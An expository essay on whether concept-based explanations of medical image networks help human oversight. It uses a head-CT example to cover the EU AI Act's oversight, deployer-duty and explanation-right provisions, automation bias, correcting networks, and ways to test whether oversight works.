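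Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. The cues must be available, and overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly. This is difficult when errors are rare. Suppose a radiologist's tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and an implausible concept ranks first in the explanation for 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The radiologist then sees 30 justified warnings and 95 false ones, and at that ratio many people would start to ignore the warnings.

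The power to act depends on factors outside the explanation. Gaube and colleagues include permission, skill, willingness and coordination with others among these factors, and the intervention must be affordable and quick enough. Someone who must clear a long list of scans before the end of a shift may understand a warning perfectly but have no time to follow it up.

Knowing that a model's reason is bad doesn't settle how to act, because its answer may still be right. If the explanation names a movement streak, the radiologist knows that the flag is poorly supported, but not whether the patient is bleeding. The sensible response is to examine the scan again rather than reject the flag.

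### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, addresses some of these links. A 2026 amendment to the Act left its fourth paragraph unchanged, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things:

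| Point | What overseers must be able to do | What a concept explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A global explanation can reveal reliance on something irrelevant |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system | Little, and it may make a wrong answer more convincing |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A local explanation can show which concepts raised the score |
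| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A reason to do so, but not the authority |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Evidence that a fault is widespread enough to justify stopping it |

Only point (c) mentions explanations, and only indirectly. Overseers must interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The article gives these tools as an example and prescribes no method. A provider might try to satisfy this point with reliable confidence scores and a good manual. All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

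The paragraph does not explicitly require explanations to be faithful, although an explanation that misdescribes the network would hardly help anyone interpret its output correctly. It also does not mention time, but the article's first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which is hard to reconcile with spending only a few seconds on each case.

Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Concept extraction needs the network's internal activations, which a hospital usually cannot access in a product it has bought. The provider would therefore have to supply the explanations, although it has an interest in making the product look sound.

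Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A checklist from the EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for EU institutions, calls for training exercises based on known failures. Global concept explanations could supply material for these exercises, such as a set of scans in which movement streaks caused false alarms.

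None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses in areas such as education, hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has mostly gained time.

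One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management was out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft's contents list includes sections on helping people interpret outputs and on testing for automation bias. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted an exceptional procedure to save time, which lets a draft skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. In that case, comments made during the enquiry go into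 the next version, so the first version may leave known problems unresolved.

### The head scan in three layers

Whether a local or a global explanation is more useful depends on who is overseeing the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight and apply each to their head-CT example. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs before they cause harm, systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts.

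In the real-time layer, the radiologist on duty sees a flag, a probability of bleeding and a highlighted region, and can override the tool. The decision concerns one patient, so the relevant explanation is local. It must take almost no extra effort to read and is most useful if it names something the radiologist can check at a glance, such as a streak and its position. A global explanation helps mainly beforehand, as part of the radiologist's training.

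Missed bleeds are harder to catch with concept explanations. The tool raises no flag, the scan may move down the worklist, and the radiologist may feel falsely reassured. Visual-TCAV and Interpretable Network Visualizations keep only evidence in favour of a class, so they cannot show what lowered the score for bleeding. If the network also has a score for "no bleeding", these methods could explain that score instead, but few radiologists would have time to read an explanation for every unflagged scan.

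In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review the tool's performance, for example weekly or monthly. A global explanation is more useful here. Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner, and the share of flags with "movement streak" as the top concept rises from 4% to 15%. A radiologist who sees only a few of these cases might not notice the increase, but the safety team can compare the flagged scans with the final diagnoses and restrict the tool to the old scanner if necessary.

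Averages can hide a problem that affects few patients. Suppose a concept dominates 30 of 3,000 flags, or 1%. If all 30 belong to patients who have had brain surgery, and that group has only 60 flags, the concept dominates half of the group's flags. The team therefore needs separate figures for different groups of patients, scanners and hospitals.

Concept explanations seem best suited to this layer because ABC's long processing time is not an obstacle there, the team can include people who understand the method's limits, and they can test a concept further before accepting it.

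In the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers check whether the tool stays within its approved use and certified performance. A global explanation might show that the tool relies on a marker that only one hospital prints on its scans. Regulators would then have reason to doubt that accuracy measured at that hospital applies elsewhere, but they would need results from other hospitals to confirm this. After a serious incident, investigators would also want the local explanation for the scan involved.

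The layers also help when one person has conflicting roles. A radiologist who must sign every report is part of the process but is also supposed to oversee the tool from a critical distance. Baum and Laux accept that one person sometimes has to do both. They recommend placing a structurally independent overseer in the systemic or compliance layer, and designing the system to reveal disagreements between the frontline user's judgement and independent benchmarks.

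### Correcting a network after finding a bad concept

Anyone who finds a suspicious concept should first confirm that the network depends on it, for example by removing the corresponding object from images and checking whether the network's answers change. The next step depends on who has access to the network. A hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial product. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and reports the problem to the vendor.

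The vendor has more options. It can change the training data, as Zhao and colleagues did when they added shadows to road scenes, or retrain the network with a penalty for using the wrong evidence. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five professionals about how they use heatmaps, then built DeepFuse, a tool for this kind of retraining.

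DeepFuse finds images in which the heatmap overlaps with objects that should not matter, such as a shopping cart in a photograph that the network classifies as showing a woman. It suggests a boundary that excludes the object, and the engineer confirms or changes the boundary. Further training reduces both the prediction errors and the network's attention to areas outside the boundary. Twelve experienced engineers used the tool over two days to revise a gender classifier. Compared with the networks produced by existing techniques, all of theirs were more accurate and had heatmaps that focused more on the right areas.

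This shows that engineers can turn an explanation into a correction, but DeepFuse uses heatmaps rather than concepts. A boundary cannot separate two properties of the same region, such as the colour and texture of a cat's fur. It also does not help with a property of the whole image, such as the greyness that may have helped networks recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

A concept vector allows a correction that needs no boundary. Let a be the activations for an image, b the average activations of images without the concept, and v the concept vector, with a length of 1. The developer can replace a with a′ before passing it to the next layer:

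```
a′ = a − ((a − b) · v) v

v = (0.6, 0.8)     b = (2, 2)     a = (6, 5)

(a − b) · v = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8
a′ = (6, 5) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 1.16)
```

Every image now has the same activation along v, so that direction gives later layers no information about whether the concept is present. The rest of the activation is unchanged.

The correction depends on how accurately the vector represents the concept. If the vector for "movement streak" also responds to faint bleeding, removing it could make the network miss real bleeds. Similarly, in the example of the safe, the filter that detected the watermark also detected a puma's whiskers. Removing the vector may also leave information about the concept in other directions. The vendor therefore has to measure the corrected network's accuracy again, both overall and on the cases that exposed the fault. If it has retrained the network,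 it also has to extract the concepts again, because the filters may have changed.

### Should anyone explain a black box?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects post hoc explanations of black box models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases these are. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

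The argument about agreement applies most directly to explanations that imitate the network, such as ERIC's rules. Methods such as ICE divide up the network's own activations and can report what they leave out. Their explanations can be incomplete but still correct about what they cover. However, SURF's results suggest that people often cannot work out the network's answer from such explanations, so Rudin's concern applies to many concept explanations too.

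Designing a network to be interpretable makes its explanations more faithful, but does not guarantee that people will understand them or recognize wrong predictions. In the HIVE experiments, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions made by ProtoPNet, an interpretable network that Rudin helped develop. FaCT's concepts are faithful by design, but people found some of them hard to understand.

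Defenders of post hoc methods can also argue that many networks are already in use and will take time to replace, so someone has to inspect them in the meantime. This is a good reason to search those networks for faults, but a weaker reason to rely on an explanation when treating a patient.

Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in use. When a developer uses a concept to look for a fault, a wrong explanation wastes some time, because tests on new images will show that the fault does not exist. When a radiologist uses a concept to justify accepting a flag, there may be no further test before the patient is treated. Rudin's objection is convincing for the radiologist's use but much less so for the developer's.

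### Automation bias in the law

Another objection is that an explanation can make people rely on a system more when they should rely on it less. The experiments on reliance give some support to this worry, and EU law recognises the underlying problem, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no clear reason in the Act's history why it names only automation bias.

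Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch between what causes the bias and who must address it. Article 14 places the duty on providers, who control the interface and the instructions. But tiredness, workload and working conditions also matter, and these depend on the deployer. A warning on the screen will do little for a radiologist at the end of a long night shift. Reading Articles 14 and 26 together, they argue that deployers should share the duty.

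The wording is also a problem because overseers must only "remain aware" of the bias. A provider could conclude that a notice is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because oversight has to be effective, and they want measures that reduce the bias itself. They suggest that the harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The standards could then reflect new findings, including those about other biases, without a change in the law.

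Measures against automation bias can also go too far. If a provider constantly reminds users that the system may be wrong, users may reject correct answers, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. An explanation that displays every weak or odd concept could have the same effect.

One reply to the objection is that the explanation cannot influence the radiologist's first judgement if they record a diagnosis before seeing the flag and its concepts. This takes extra time and gives up some of the benefit of triage, so it may be practical only for a sample of cases. Recording the diagnosis first would also give the systemic layer a record of how often people change a correct answer after seeing the tool's output.

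Overseers would still be exposed to a slower kind of influence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that they now recognise danger the way it does. The clinician may no longer be able to judge the system independently, even when overriding it. Concept explanations could speed this up, since they teach overseers to see images in terms of the network's concepts. A radiologist who has learned to look for the five concepts the network relies on most may overlook a sixth sign that the network also misses. Gaube and colleagues add that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, so hospitals would have to keep training people to read scans without it.

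### Responsibility without control

Oversight can also shift blame to people who had no real chance to prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can scapegoat overseers, and that simply having an overseer can create an illusion of control. Productivity targets make this worse if they reward overseers for accepting outputs quickly.

Explanations could add to the problem by increasing radiologists' responsibility without giving them any more control. If a radiologist accepts a false flag, the hospital can point out that "movement streak" was on the screen, even if the radiologist had ten seconds for the scan and no training in what the concepts mean. Without the explanation, the radiologist could have said that nothing indicated an error.

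The usual reply is that the person who answers for a decision should have the authority, time and training to change it, and that someone in the systemic layer should be responsible for faults that a frontline user cannot correct. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who monitors what, who may intervene and how. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two people had overlapping oversight roles, so each might have left the task to the other.

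A template can reveal such gaps but cannot make an organisation close them. Deployers save money by giving overseers little time, and concept explanations don't change that incentive.

### What a stored explanation can prove

Accountability concerns who must answer for a decision afterwards, and on what evidence. Suppose the hospital stores the scan, the tool's answer, the concepts shown, and how and when the radiologist responded. An auditor can then establish that the explanation was available and that the radiologist accepted the flag after four seconds, but not whether the radiologist read the explanation or whether the named concept influenced the network.

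The auditor must also be able to reproduce the explanation. Different example images can give the same unit different names, and two runs of a method can produce different concepts. The record should therefore identify the version of the network, the extraction method, its settings and the images behind each concept. Keeping this record and choosing the method in advance would prevent a provider from trying several methods after an incident and presenting the most flattering result.

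Patterns across many records are more informative than a single case. Suppose an implausible concept ranked first in the explanation for 40 of 400 flags, and radiologists accepted 38 of those 40, usually within five seconds. This would suggest they were not using the explanations. It would not prove automation bias, because most of the 38 flags may have been correct.

Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that, in court cases, a single decision will rarely prove that automation bias affected the outcome, and that recreating the situation as an experiment would usually be too expensive. They expect courts to depend on expert testimony about the conditions of oversight, with evidence such as time stamps and the information overseers received. Good records are therefore important, but the European standard on logging is also unfinished, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

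People affected by a decision need a different explanation than an auditor does, and Article 86 of the AI Act gives some of them a right to one. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

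Suppose a university uses a network to detect cheating in online exams. The network flags a student, mainly because of the concept "phone", and a panel then fails the student. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the network would explain only the flag. Article 86 also covers what happened afterwards, such as whether the panel watched the recording and what else it considered.

It could still be a useful part, because the student might be able to show that the object was a calculator, which they could not have done with only a probability of cheating. BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues on behalf of European consumer organisations that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. Austria's Sozialministerium, in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or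 take legal action. An unnamed group of image patches, like those ABC produces, would probably not be clear enough for this purpose.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover a CT tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, although Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients. Other laws may give patients a right to an explanation.

It is also unclear when the right takes practical effect. The law firm Steptoe writes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in a postponed section, and a right that depends on that classification may be hard to enforce without them.

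### Testing whether oversight works

An organisation can satisfy every formal requirement and still have overseers who miss most errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to see whether the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes few resources, but it shows only that the preconditions for oversight exist. The second is an experiment that measures whether overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and correct the right outputs.

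Experiments cost more than checklists and require expertise in psychology. Their results may not apply to another hospital, and it is unclear how often to repeat the experiments when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always claim afterwards that it did its best.

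An experiment on concept explanations could compare radiologists who see the concepts with others who see only the flag, under their normal workload. But if the tool is wrong on 2% of scans, a set of 500 contains only about ten errors, and the difference between catching five and catching seven could easily be chance. Researchers can add more scans with known errors, but radiologists who encounter errors often may become more alert than they would be at work.

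Such a test should record which step fails. After each case, researchers could ask the radiologist what the concept meant, whether it suggested an error, and what they were able to do about it. If radiologists misread the concepts, the developer can change the names or the display. If they understand the concepts but accept wrong flags because they have no time, a better explanation will not help, and the hospital needs to change the workload.
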